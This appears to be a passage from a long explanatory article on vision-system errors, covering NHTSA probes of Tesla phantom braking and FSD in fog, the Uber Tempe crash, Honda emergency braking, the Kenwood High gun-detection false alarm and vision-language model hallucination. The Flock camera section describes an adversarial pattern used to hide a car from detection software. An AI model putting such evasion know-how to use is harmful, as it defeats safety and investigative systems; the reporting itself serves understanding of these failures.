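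About 15% of the frames contained a miss. In 1,000 frames, TRIM would catch about 145 of the 152 with a miss and raise about 643 false alarms, so a car that slowed down at every alarm would do so in almost four frames out of five. With a threshold that catches only half of the frames with a miss, TRIM would catch 76 and raise about 203 false alarms. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present TRIM as an additional signal that takes little compute and do not claim that it can ensure safety alone.

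## Braking for nothing and failing to see: investigations of cars on the road

Cars already on sale also slow down for false alarms, often enough that drivers have a name for it, phantom braking. The evidence comes from complaints and crash reports instead of labelled images, so investigators have to work out what was in front of the camera from the driver's memory and whatever data the manufacturer hands over. But unlike most of the experiments so far, investigations cover what whole cars did in ordinary traffic.

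### Slowing down on an empty road

On 16 February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, opened an investigation of phantom braking in Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2022), the document that opened the investigation, lists 354 complaints over nine months among an estimated 416,000 cars. Owners described cars that braked suddenly at highway speed with driver assistance switched on, often several times in one drive, but none reported a crash.

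NHTSA closed the case, PE22002, on 29 June 2026 without any action by Tesla. By then it covered 695,000 cars. According to the closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2026), the agency had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla had 25,731 reports. Without duplicates the total was 25,900, or about one for every 27 cars. There were still no crashes or injuries.

In the typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Losing 10 mph in three seconds is a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, about the same as ordinary braking for a red light. Losing 20 mph in one second is 8.9 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit of tyre grip on a dry road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped nor left their lane.

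Whether such a slowdown causes a collision depends on the car behind. Suppose its driver brakes in exactly the same way, but τ seconds later. The gap between the cars then shrinks by

Δv · τ

where Δv is the speed lost. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a loss of 20 mph costs 13.4 metres. At 70 mph, a driver two seconds behind starts with 63 metres and has plenty left. A driver half a second behind starts with less than 16 and ends up about two metres from the bumper. If the first car braked to a standstill, the gap would shrink by 47 metres, and anyone following by less than a second and a half would hit it.

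NHTSA cited the small loss of distance and "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers" as reasons for closing the case, but said that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists. The record supports the low hazard fairly well. None of the 25,900 reports involved a crash, so the chance of a crash per reported slowdown is probably below 1 in 8,600, provided that owners who crashed were at least as likely to report it as owners who were only startled. They probably were, although a driver hit from behind may have just blamed the other driver.

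It is harder to say why the complaints stopped. Tesla released two software updates aimed at unexpected braking in February and March 2022, and NHTSA counted only 45 reports in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. But the updates came when publicity was at its height. Complaints had risen from 99 at the end of 2021 to more than 300 by mid-February, and NHTSA found that they followed public events, including a recall, press coverage and the opening of its own investigation. (NHTSA's closing document puts the mid-February total at 314 and its opening document at 354, without explaining the difference.) About 70% of the complaints to the agency came after the investigation opened. Complaints would have fallen as attention faded, even if the cars had kept braking unexpectedly, and some owners must have got used to it or stopped using cruise control.

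Reports per mile driven would help distinguish these explanations, but NHTSA published no mileage. Still, lost interest alone probably doesn't explain why a fleet of this size produced only three reports in six months. Phantom braking in these cars has probably become much rarer, and the updates are probably part of the reason.

### What made the cars brake

Nobody outside Tesla can say how many of the 25,900 reports began with a vision model error, but two pieces of evidence suggest that some did. Many drivers described sunny roads with shadows across them, and a detector might mistake such shadows for obstacles. Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data also matched the company's change in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The cameras may have produced more false detections after the change, or they may have produced the same number without radar data to correct them.

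Other causes would have felt the same to the driver, who would see an empty lane and report phantom braking. A map may contain a wrong speed limit. Radar, in the cars that still had it, can return an echo from a bridge. A planner may react to a lorry in the next lane because it predicts that the lorry will pull out.

A car can brake unnecessarily because it misjudges the speed of a real vehicle, as a Tesla recall from the same period shows. Tesla released a new version of its driver-assistance software on 23 October 2021, withdrew it after reports of false emergency braking, and then recalled 11,704 cars (Claims Journal, 2021). According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, a communication fault made the video networks on one of the car's chips run less consistently than they should. When other vehicles were nearby, the networks could then produce negative speeds for them, and the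 car warned of a collision or braked. The networks had detected real vehicles and got only their speeds wrong, so testing them on still images would probably not have revealed the fault.

Tesla had data that could have distinguished some of these causes. In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), NHTSA mentions 148 video clips that Tesla had evidently reviewed and classed as false-positive slowdowns, and asks how hard and how long the car braked in each. The agency also asks which target, if any, the car had detected in each complaint. A recorded target would show that the perception software had reported an object, but not whether a shadow or a vehicle in the next lane had caused the report. The closing document gives no breakdown by target or cause.

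NHTSA also narrowed the scope of the case. In 2024 its definition of the alleged defect included unnecessary emergency braking. In the closing document, it treats automatic emergency braking as a separate system and limits the defect to slowdowns under cruise control and related driver-assistance features. The absence of crashes is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a car makes an unnecessary emergency stop.

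Nobody could identify an attack from records like these either. If a striped pattern like the one that triggered emergency braking in the stereo-camera experiment made a car brake, the driver would report braking on an empty road, just as they would if a shadow had caused it. Attacks are very unlikely to explain thousands of slowdowns across a whole country, but the complaints can't rule out an isolated one.

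### Glare, fog and dust

The opposite error, failing to see, has led to far fewer reports, but every report is of a crash. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA opened EA26002, an investigation of how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software performs when glare, fog or airborne dust makes it hard for the cameras to see. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision. In its opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), the agency estimates that 3,203,754 cars have the software and lists nine crashes, including one that killed a person and one that injured a person.

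Detectors miss vehicles in fog partly because fog reduces the contrast between an object and its background. Contrast falls roughly as e^(−3d/V), where d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility. With a visibility of 100 metres, a vehicle 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast, and one 80 metres away keeps 9%. A car at 65 mph needs about 114 metres to stop if its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. By the time a vehicle ahead is visible enough to detect, a car at that speed is too close to stop, however good its detector is. The car therefore needs a system that responds to the fog itself, by slowing the car or alerting the driver before any vehicle appears.

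When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, meant to recognise poor camera visibility and warn the driver. The system resembles the monitors that researchers have built to predict missed detections, and its failure is the alleged defect in EA26002. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it either did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In each of the additional crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

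An alert one second before impact is almost useless at 65 mph. The car travels 29 metres in that second, and a driver who has been watching the road casually will need most of that time to react.

Tesla began work on an improved version of the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the improved version might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA is concerned about the updated version as well as the original.

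On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public, and its title does not establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Frequent false alerts would be an obvious reason, since they annoy drivers, but a quieter alert is also easier to miss in the few cases that matter.

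In Question 16, NHTSA asks Tesla for every change it has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and false braking in poor visibility, with the counts of correct and incorrect detections, and for any resulting increase in misses. Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer, and NHTSA (2026) gave it until 23 September. EA26002 has reached the engineering analysis stage, which typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The investigation was apparently still under way on 5 December 2026, when *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-written article on a Chinese news site, described it as current.

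### Why misses look rare

The 25,900 reports of phantom braking and nine crashes in poor visibility do not show that false detections are thousands of times more common than misses, because drivers are more likely to notice a false detection. Drivers feel every phantom braking because it is unexpected. But if FSD fails to detect a stationary lorry in fog and the driver sees it and brakes, the driver may never learn that the software missed it.

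The sources of the two cases fit this explanation. NHTSA learned of two of the nine crashes in EA26002 from Tesla, and of the other seven from press reports or the crash reports that companies must file with the agency when driver assistance was in use. None was reported through a consumer complaint. Investigators hear of almost no misses except those that end in a crash, so the known misses are bound to look rare and severe. Misses are probably more dangerous than brief slowdowns, but their true frequency is unknown.

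Even the number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

Dividing the nine crashes by 3.2 million cars does not give a useful crash rate, because many owners may seldom use FSD and most driving takes place in clear weather. If 1% of FSD miles were driven in glare, fog or dust, the crash rate per mile in those conditions would be 100 times the rate calculated by spreading the same crashes over all FSD miles. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would show how much drivers use FSD but not how many of those miles they drive in those conditions.

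### The one-second delay in Tempe

An earlier crash is the clearest case of a measure against false alarms slowing a car's response to a real person. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the system had recorded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

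| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
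| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

In the Tempe crash, the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the end, but repeatedly mislabeled her. The crash is good evidence of how a wrong label can affect the software that receives it, but not of how often camera-based detectors fail, because the wrong labels came from radar and lidar.

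Two design decisions turned the labels into a wrong prediction of her path. The system did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never labelled her a pedestrian. It also discarded an object's tracking history whenever the label changed, so it could not use her earlier positions to predict where she was going. If the label was "other", the system assumed that she was standing still. If it was "vehicle" or "bicycle" and lasted long enough, the system assumed that she was moving along the lane, as traffic does. A tracker that ignored the labels and extended the line through her last few positions would have done better, because she was walking steadily across the road.

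At 3.9 seconds the car was 74 metres away and travelling at 44.8 mph. It could have stopped in that distance by braking at 2.7 metres per second squared, which would hardly have alarmed passengers.

The system concluded only 1.2 seconds before the impact that she was in the car's path and that avoiding her would take emergency braking. It then took no action for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert the operator. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily.

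Removing the one-second delay alone would have changed little. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when it began. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and had also limited how fast the braking could build up. Within those limits, braking at once would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35. The system was also designed not to brake hard when braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it, as was the case here. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

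Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved her. Uber had it switched off whenever the automated system was driving, because the two radars might have interfered with each other and the brakes could have received conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, emergency braking began 1.4 seconds before the impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her movement. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real chance of avoiding the collision was lower.

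The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, not the software. She had looked down towards her phone from six seconds until one second before the impact, and the board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors. Uber had treated the operator as the main safeguard in emergencies, and so could accept a system that did little in them. FSD depends on its driver in a similar way, and a driver who believes Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" is less likely to be watching the road in fog. This is why NHTSA's questions to Tesla also cover such statements.

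After the crash, Uber changed the system so that it keeps an object's history when the label changes and brakes as hard as it is allowed to even if it cannot avoid the collision. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available while the automated system drives.

### What a delay costs

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, because braking harder or more often than necessary can lead to rear-end collisions. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in the previous 18 months, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

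Like a tracker that waits for several matching frames, a delay filters out short false detections at the price of some distance. If a car at speed v detects an obstacle at distance d, waits for a time T and then brakes at a constant rate a, it hits the obstacle at a speed of

√(v² − 2a(d − vT))

or stops in time if the number under the root is negative. Take a car at 20 metres per second (45 mph) that detects a pedestrian 30 metres ahead and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. Without a delay, it stops after 28.6 metres. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, which is three frames of a typical camera, it hits the pedestrian at 6 mph. With 0.3 seconds the speed is 18 mph, and with Uber's full second it is 36 mph. For the pedestrian, waiting that long is hardly better than a miss.

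A higher confidence threshold has a similar effect. A distant pedestrian may score 0.3 at first and 0.7 a moment later, so raising the threshold delays the first report even if the detector eventually finds the pedestrian. Engineers who tune a system to reduce false braking should therefore measure how much later it brakes for real obstacles.

How much delay is acceptable depends on how much harm false braking does. The cars in PE22002 slowed by 10 or 20 mph, and their drivers could override them. Judged by those cases alone, false braking does almost no harm, and it would be right to accept a great deal of it for a few more detections, but other cars have braked harder.

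### When false braking causes crashes

NHTSA opened a case on Honda's automatic emergency braking five days after it opened the Tesla case. *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (NHTSA, 2022) lists 278 complaints and six crashes among an estimated 1,732,000 Accord and CR-V cars. In a complaint quoted by Carrier Management (2022), one owner said the car "came to a complete stop on the interstate" until another vehicle hit it from behind. Two people suffered injuries.

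NHTSA upgraded its investigation of inadvertent automatic braking in Honda cars on 15 April 2024. By then it had received 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury, according to *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (NHTSA, 2024). With reports from other sources, chiefly Honda, the totals were 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to the defect. The investigation then covered 2,997,604 cars, according to the car-buying site Invoice Pricing. Honda suggested that some customers had not understood the system and its limits, but NHTSA notes that many owners alleged that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. The agency has also looked into the Honda Insight and Passport, for which it lists 475 reports among 295,125 cars, with three crashes and eight injuries.

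The difference from Tesla is far too large to be chance. Of the complaints about the Accord and CR-V, 2.4% alleged a crash. At that rate, about 28 of the 1,182 complaints in PE22002 would have alleged one, but none did. Owners of either make are more likely to complain if they have crashed, so a difference in braking is the better explanation. An emergency system brakes hard and can stop the car completely. By the simple calculation for the car behind, a complete stop from 70 mph uses up three and a half times as much of the gap as a loss of 20 mph.

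The Honda false-braking case has 47 reported crashes among 3.0 million cars, while EA26002, which concerns FSD in poor visibility, has nine among 3.2 million. This reverses the usual ranking of the two errors, in which failing to see is worse. The comparison is rough because emergency braking is active on nearly every trip, FSD is active only when a driver turns it on, and crash counts ignore severity. Even so, false braking is clearly not harmless in general. The danger depends as much on traffic density as on the system, since the same emergency stop is a nuisance on an empty road at night but a serious hazard on a crowded motorway.

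Two recent deaths may belong to the same category. In October 2025, two 2020 Model 3 cars stopped in freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona, and other vehicles struck them, killing both drivers. According to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Tesla's reports to NHTSA confirm that a driver-assistance system was engaged. PE22002 excluded both cars because it covered only the 2021 and 2022 model years. The cause may have been a false detection, but driver-assistance systems can also stop a car when the driver no longer responds, which would look the same to an observer. Tesla had the crash narratives and software versions redacted as confidential. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report further deaths revealed by redacted federal filings. Without the narratives, outsiders cannot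 tell whether a false detection, a missed object or a fault unrelated to vision caused a crash.

The Tesla and Honda records suggest that cars could reduce the trade-off by responding mildly at first to a doubtful detection. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 45 mph has a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. If the car brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, during the second in which it checks the detection, and then brakes fully, it hits the pedestrian at 25 mph instead of 36. If the detection is false, the car has lost less than 7 mph, a milder slowdown than those Tesla owners reported 25,900 times without a crash.

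## Security cameras: a car not recognised and a snack bag taken for a gun

People usually decide how to act on a security camera's records and alerts, which should leave more time to check a doubtful detection than there is in a moving car. In a 2026 demonstration, a researcher deliberately caused a camera's software to miss a car. At an American school in 2025, gun-detection software raised a false alarm without anyone trying to fool it. In both cases, the consequences depended heavily on what happened after the model produced its output.

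### A Toyota at Def Con

Flock Safety makes roadside cameras that read licence plates. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car*, the company says its system can also identify a vehicle by its make, colour, body style and details such as damage or a roof rack. A car with only its plate hidden could therefore still appear in the records.

Bill Swearingen, a security researcher, wants to stop camera software from recognising a vehicle at all. In August 2026, he and the YouTube channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. "We proved it was effective," he said afterwards, TechSpot reported. Bitdefender, a security company, wrote that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing.

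Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes Donut Media's video of its tests, which came out a few weeks later and shows weaker results. The software was more than 90% confident that the uncovered Yaris was a vehicle. When the team put the pattern on the car's body, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera missed the car only after the team had covered so much of it that the driver's view was blocked. It isn't clear whether the video shows the Def Con drive or a separate session, so the failures don't necessarily contradict the August reports, but they do show that the attack was much less reliable than those reports implied.

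According to Swearingen, the camera saves a picture only if its software is at least 75% confident that it sees a vehicle. Neither Carscoops nor TechSpot reports a reply from Flock, so he is the only source for this figure. If it is right, the high threshold helps an attacker, because lowering the software's confidence from 90% to just under 75% is enough to keep a car from being recorded.

### What the demonstration leaves open

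Fast Company Middle East describes Swearingen's 31 million tests as digital tests on 11 computer-vision models. Swearingen says that these open-source models include software used in systems associated with Flock, with Axon's police body cameras and with the face-recognition company Clearview AI. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* concludes that the patterns can fool those products too, but the tests don't establish that. A company may have retrained the open model or combined it with other checks, and a digital test can leave out the changes in distance and light that weaken printed patterns outdoors. Published sign attacks also mostly failed on commercial cars, so the Yaris's early failures are not surprising.

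The published accounts also mention no test of the same car under an equally large plain covering. Such a covering might lower the score without any computed pattern, because it would hide most of the parts that make a car look like a car. The road-poster experiments included a similar comparison, which showed how much the optimisation added. Carscoops and TechSpot do not give the number of passes, the car's speed or its distance from the camera. The demonstration shows that a heavily covered car can get past a Flock camera at least once, but not how much of the effect came from the pattern.

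Evading one camera is also much easier than evading every camera on a journey. If a pattern had an independent 90% chance of defeating each camera, a driver would pass ten cameras without being recorded only 35% of the time. A single record could be enough for the police to work out which part of a city the car was in.

The accounts leave some doubt about what a miss would mean for an investigation. According to TechSpot, a car with the pattern still appears in the footage. The miss would then defeat only the automatic search, and a detective could find the car by eye, probably very quickly, since Carscoops' reporter thought the Yaris would stand out among a million other cars. But if the camera saves no picture below the threshold, as Swearingen says, the detective may have nothing to look at, and the miss would defeat the whole system.

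### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with friends from football practice. He told The Banner, a local news outlet, that he had eaten a bag of crisps and put the empty bag in his pocket. Omnilert, the software the school system uses to search camera images for guns, had flagged him. Police officers arrived, pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found the bag. Allen later said his first thought was "was I about to die?", according to ABC17 News.

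Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police and a county councilman, gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and an official with the police department review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
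| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The reviewers corrected the software's mistake within about two minutes, and the police arrived 17 minutes after that. Under the official procedure, trained staff in the school safety department check every alert and call the police only if they validate it. Other administrators receive the alerts and cancellations for information only.

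Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and reported in November. According to The Banner, the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone screen could miss the text message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed it only after speaking to the police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

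Omnilert and the inspector general explain the false detection differently. A company spokesperson said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general found that the bag had not caused the alert, and attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item extending slightly beyond his fingers. Both explanations are plausible, since a detector can report an unfamiliar object as a familiar one if enough of its features match. An engineer could find out which is right by running the detector on the image with the item removed, then with the hand in a different position. The Banner's account of the investigation mentions no such test.

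The company and the school system said that the technology had worked as intended, and GovTech's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reports that the superintendent defended its use. That is reasonable for the software alone, which is designed to flag anything that might be a gun and leave the decision to people, and three people quickly made the right decision. But the school system had bought the software to protect students, and the software and the response to its alert together put one in danger.

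### One real gun in a thousand alerts

Even an extremely accurate gun detector will produce mostly false alarms in schools, because real guns are so rare there. Baltimore County's schools reported having 7,000 cameras. If the software checked one image from each camera every minute, it would examine about 10 million images a day. With only one false alarm per 10 million images, a far better rate than that of the detectors described so far, it would still raise about one false alarm a day.

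If a real gun appears once in three years and the software is certain to detect it, those three years bring 1,095 false alarms and one true alert. About one alert in 1,100 is true. In general, if a fraction p of views contain a gun, the software detects a gun with probability r, and it raises a false alarm on a fraction f of the other views, the probability that an alert is true is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

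Here r is already 1, meaning the software detects every gun, so better detection can't raise the share of alerts that are true. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would make about one alert in 110 true. For half of the alerts to be true, the software could raise only one false alarm per 11 billion views.

Baltimore County's experience is at least consistent with this. The Banner reports that Omnilert has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Even the alerts that did may not all have involved a gun.

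Stolen cars show how much the base rate matters. Jalopnik cites a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of the cars that Flock cameras flagged as stolen were false positives, so about two thirds of the alerts were correct. This doesn't require a more accurate model. If one passing car in 1,000 were stolen and the system caught them all, it could wrongly flag one car in 2,000 and still be right two thirds of the time. Its false alarm rate would be 5,000 times that of the imaginary gun detector. (Some wrong flags may also have nothing to do with vision, because a camera can read a plate correctly and match it to an outdated police list.)

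An officer answering a gun alert therefore needs to know that it is almost certainly false, but that ignoring it could be disastrous. Human reviewers are meant to separate the one real gun from the thousand false alarms before anyone is sent to the school.

### When a cancellation does not arrive

Review can fail in two ways. The reviewers may validate a false alarm, or they may cancel it and someone may call the police anyway. If e is the share of false alarms that the reviewers validate and b is the share of cancelled alerts that still bring the police, the number of needless police visits in the three-year example is

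1,095 × (e + (1 − e)b)

If reviewers are wrong 1% of the time and their cancellations always get through, there are 11 visits instead of 1,095. If 1% of cancellations also fail to get through, there are 22. Perfect reviewers would reduce that only to 11, and the school system could prevent the remaining 11 only by making sure that cancellations reach everyone who might act.

The risk grows with the number of people who receive the alert. At Kenwood there were 15, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Suppose that 12 people besides the reviewers receive each alert, and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of missing the cancellation and calling the police. The chance that at least one of them does so is

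b = 1 − 0.999¹² ≈ 1.2%

or about 13 needless visits in three years, even though every recipient is very careful.

The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that training take place twice a year. Investigators could not verify that the original training took place, because they received no attendance records. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the school system agreed to adopt the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators in November 2025. Changing how people receive alerts is probably more reliable than training, because even a well-trained principal can overlook a message while looking at an enlarged picture of what may be a gun.

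The school system could go further and send the alert to other staff only after the reviewers had validated it. At Kenwood, this would have prevented the police visit. In a real attack, it could delay the alert by a minute or two, during which a principal might have locked the doors. Uber's one-second delay also traded time for fewer false alarms, but here people would use the time to examine the evidence.

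A check by the police would cost less. At Kenwood, the police department already had the information it needed, because one of its officials had helped cancel the alert and ten of its members had received it. But the call to the precinct took a different route, and by the time officers set out, an alert that three people had dismissed had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The inspector general warned that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, and that this could create dangerous situations. If precincts checked such calls with the school safety office first, they could still learn that an alert had been cancelled. Police might send a car anyway, in case the caller had seen something else, but the officers would have less reason to arrive with their guns drawn.

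Another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, in the same county, on 7 November 2025, two days after the school system held a safety meeting for staff. Police searched the premises and found no weapon, according to Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security* (2025), an AI-assisted local news report. If the reviewers validated the alert, better handling of cancellations would not have prevented the police visit.

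The Kenwood incident also led city and county leaders to propose reviewing the AI security systems under contract, Parker and Pryce report in *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained*. The county's schools had agreed to pay Omnilert $2.6 million, and the city's had a $5.5 million contract with another supplier, Evolv.

### Who is harmed

The Flock demonstration harmed nobody. If the attack became reliable, it would harm people who need the camera's records, such as the owner of a stolen car, and benefit the driver who caused the miss. Swearingen wants to let people "opt out of being tracked", and someone who shares his view of surveillance would welcome many of these misses.

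Allen did nothing to cause the false detection and could not have prevented it. A month later he was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had seized him, his grandfather Lamont Davis told The Banner. False detections by Flock's cameras also affect the person in view. Jalopnik reports that police detained Joel Feder, a motoring journalist, after a camera wrongly flagged the car he was driving as stolen. A hacker who deliberately triggered a false gun alert would put a student in the same danger Allen faced, so the kind of error matters more here than whether anyone intended it.

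Allen is Black, and Davis believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no evidence of bias and noted that the software analyzes moving objects, not race or gender. That doesn't rule out bias, because a detector that receives no information about race can still make more false detections for one group, for example if a dark object stands out less against darker skin in poor light. Comparing false alarm rates between groups would test this, but The Banner's account of the findings doesn't include them. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police if the students had been white, which can't be determined by testing the software.

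Whether a gun detector does more good than harm depends largely on how well people handle its mistakes. In the three-year example, if three reviewers each spend two minutes on every false alarm, the total is about 110 hours, which is not much work for detecting a real gun in time. If every false alarm from the same detector, at the same threshold, instead brought armed officers to a student, 1,095 students would go through what Allen did. A school system can tell which case it is closer to only if it counts how often the police come after a cancelled alert, as well as how often the software is wrong.

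## Models that describe scenes: invented objects and misleading text

A gun detector can report only the types of object on its list, but a vision-language model answers in ordinary words and can name almost anything, including an object that isn't there (an object hallucination). Its answer usually comes without a box to check or a score to compare with a threshold, so the error is harder to catch than a detector's false box.

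### From patches to words

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that researchers still use as a test case, has a typical design. It divides a picture of 336 × 336 pixels into 576 patches of 14 × 14 pixels each. An image encoder turns the patches into features, and a small network called the projector converts these into tokens, the units in which a language model handles text. The language model receives the image tokens along with the question's tokens. As *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the encoder and projector work independently of the language model, and the image tokens stay fixed while it writes. The language model therefore can't go back to the pixels for a small detail that the encoder lost.

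The model writes the answer one token at a time, with probability

p(w₁ | V, Q) × p(w₂ | V, Q, w₁) × p(w₃ | V, Q, w₁, w₂) × …

where V is the image, Q the question and w₁, w₂ and so on the tokens of the answer. Each word depends on the image and on the words before it, and nothing forces the image to count for much. After "a table set with a knife and a", the word "fork" is likely whatever the picture contains.

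For a yes-or-no question, the balance is easiest to see in the margin

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

Suppose a model is asked whether an image contains a fork. The knife and plate contribute +2 to the margin in favor of "yes", and the empty place where a fork would lie contributes −2.5. The margin is −0.5, so the model answers "no" with a probability of 62%. If blur weakens the evidence from the empty place to −1.9, the margin rises to +0.1 and the answer becomes "yes". Real networks do not separate the two influences this neatly, but the example shows how a small loss of visual evidence can produce an invented object.

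### Why a model names absent objects

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) measured how often models report an object based on its surroundings alone. They took pictures that contained an object and removed it by blacking out its exact pixels, blacking out the whole box around it, or having an image generator replace it with something unrelated. The table gives the share of "yes" answers when they asked the models whether the object was there.

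| Model | Object visible | Pixels blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

The results in the second column look worse than they are, because a black shape with the outline of a baseball glove is good evidence of a glove. Replacing the object leaves no such clue. The newer models did better than LLaVA-1.5 in that test, but most of them still reported the missing object about a third of the time.

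Models also rely less on the image towards the end of long answers. *Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the training examples. GPT-4 wrote many of them from captions and lists of bounding boxes, without seeing the images, and tended to finish with remarks about the atmosphere or guesses about what was happening. These examples match their images less closely after the first few sentences, and the answers of models trained on them show the same decline. Some of the decline would probably happen anyway, since a description that starts with the obvious objects has only small and doubtful ones left.

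Training also gives the model little reason to admit that it can't see something. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best model that uses the image with the best model that ignores it. The difference in their training loss is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer A, given the question alone or the question and the image. If the answer to some kind of question is "yes" nine times in ten and the image always settles it, the difference is 0.47 bits per question. With ten equally likely answers it would be 3.3 bits. Training therefore does favour looking at the image, but only weakly when the answer is easy to guess. And because every training question comes with its proper picture, training never rewards a refusal.

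Their best evidence is an experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model initially answered 45% of questions about blank or wrong images as if it had the right image. After more training on ordinary questions with the right images, it did so 96% of the time.

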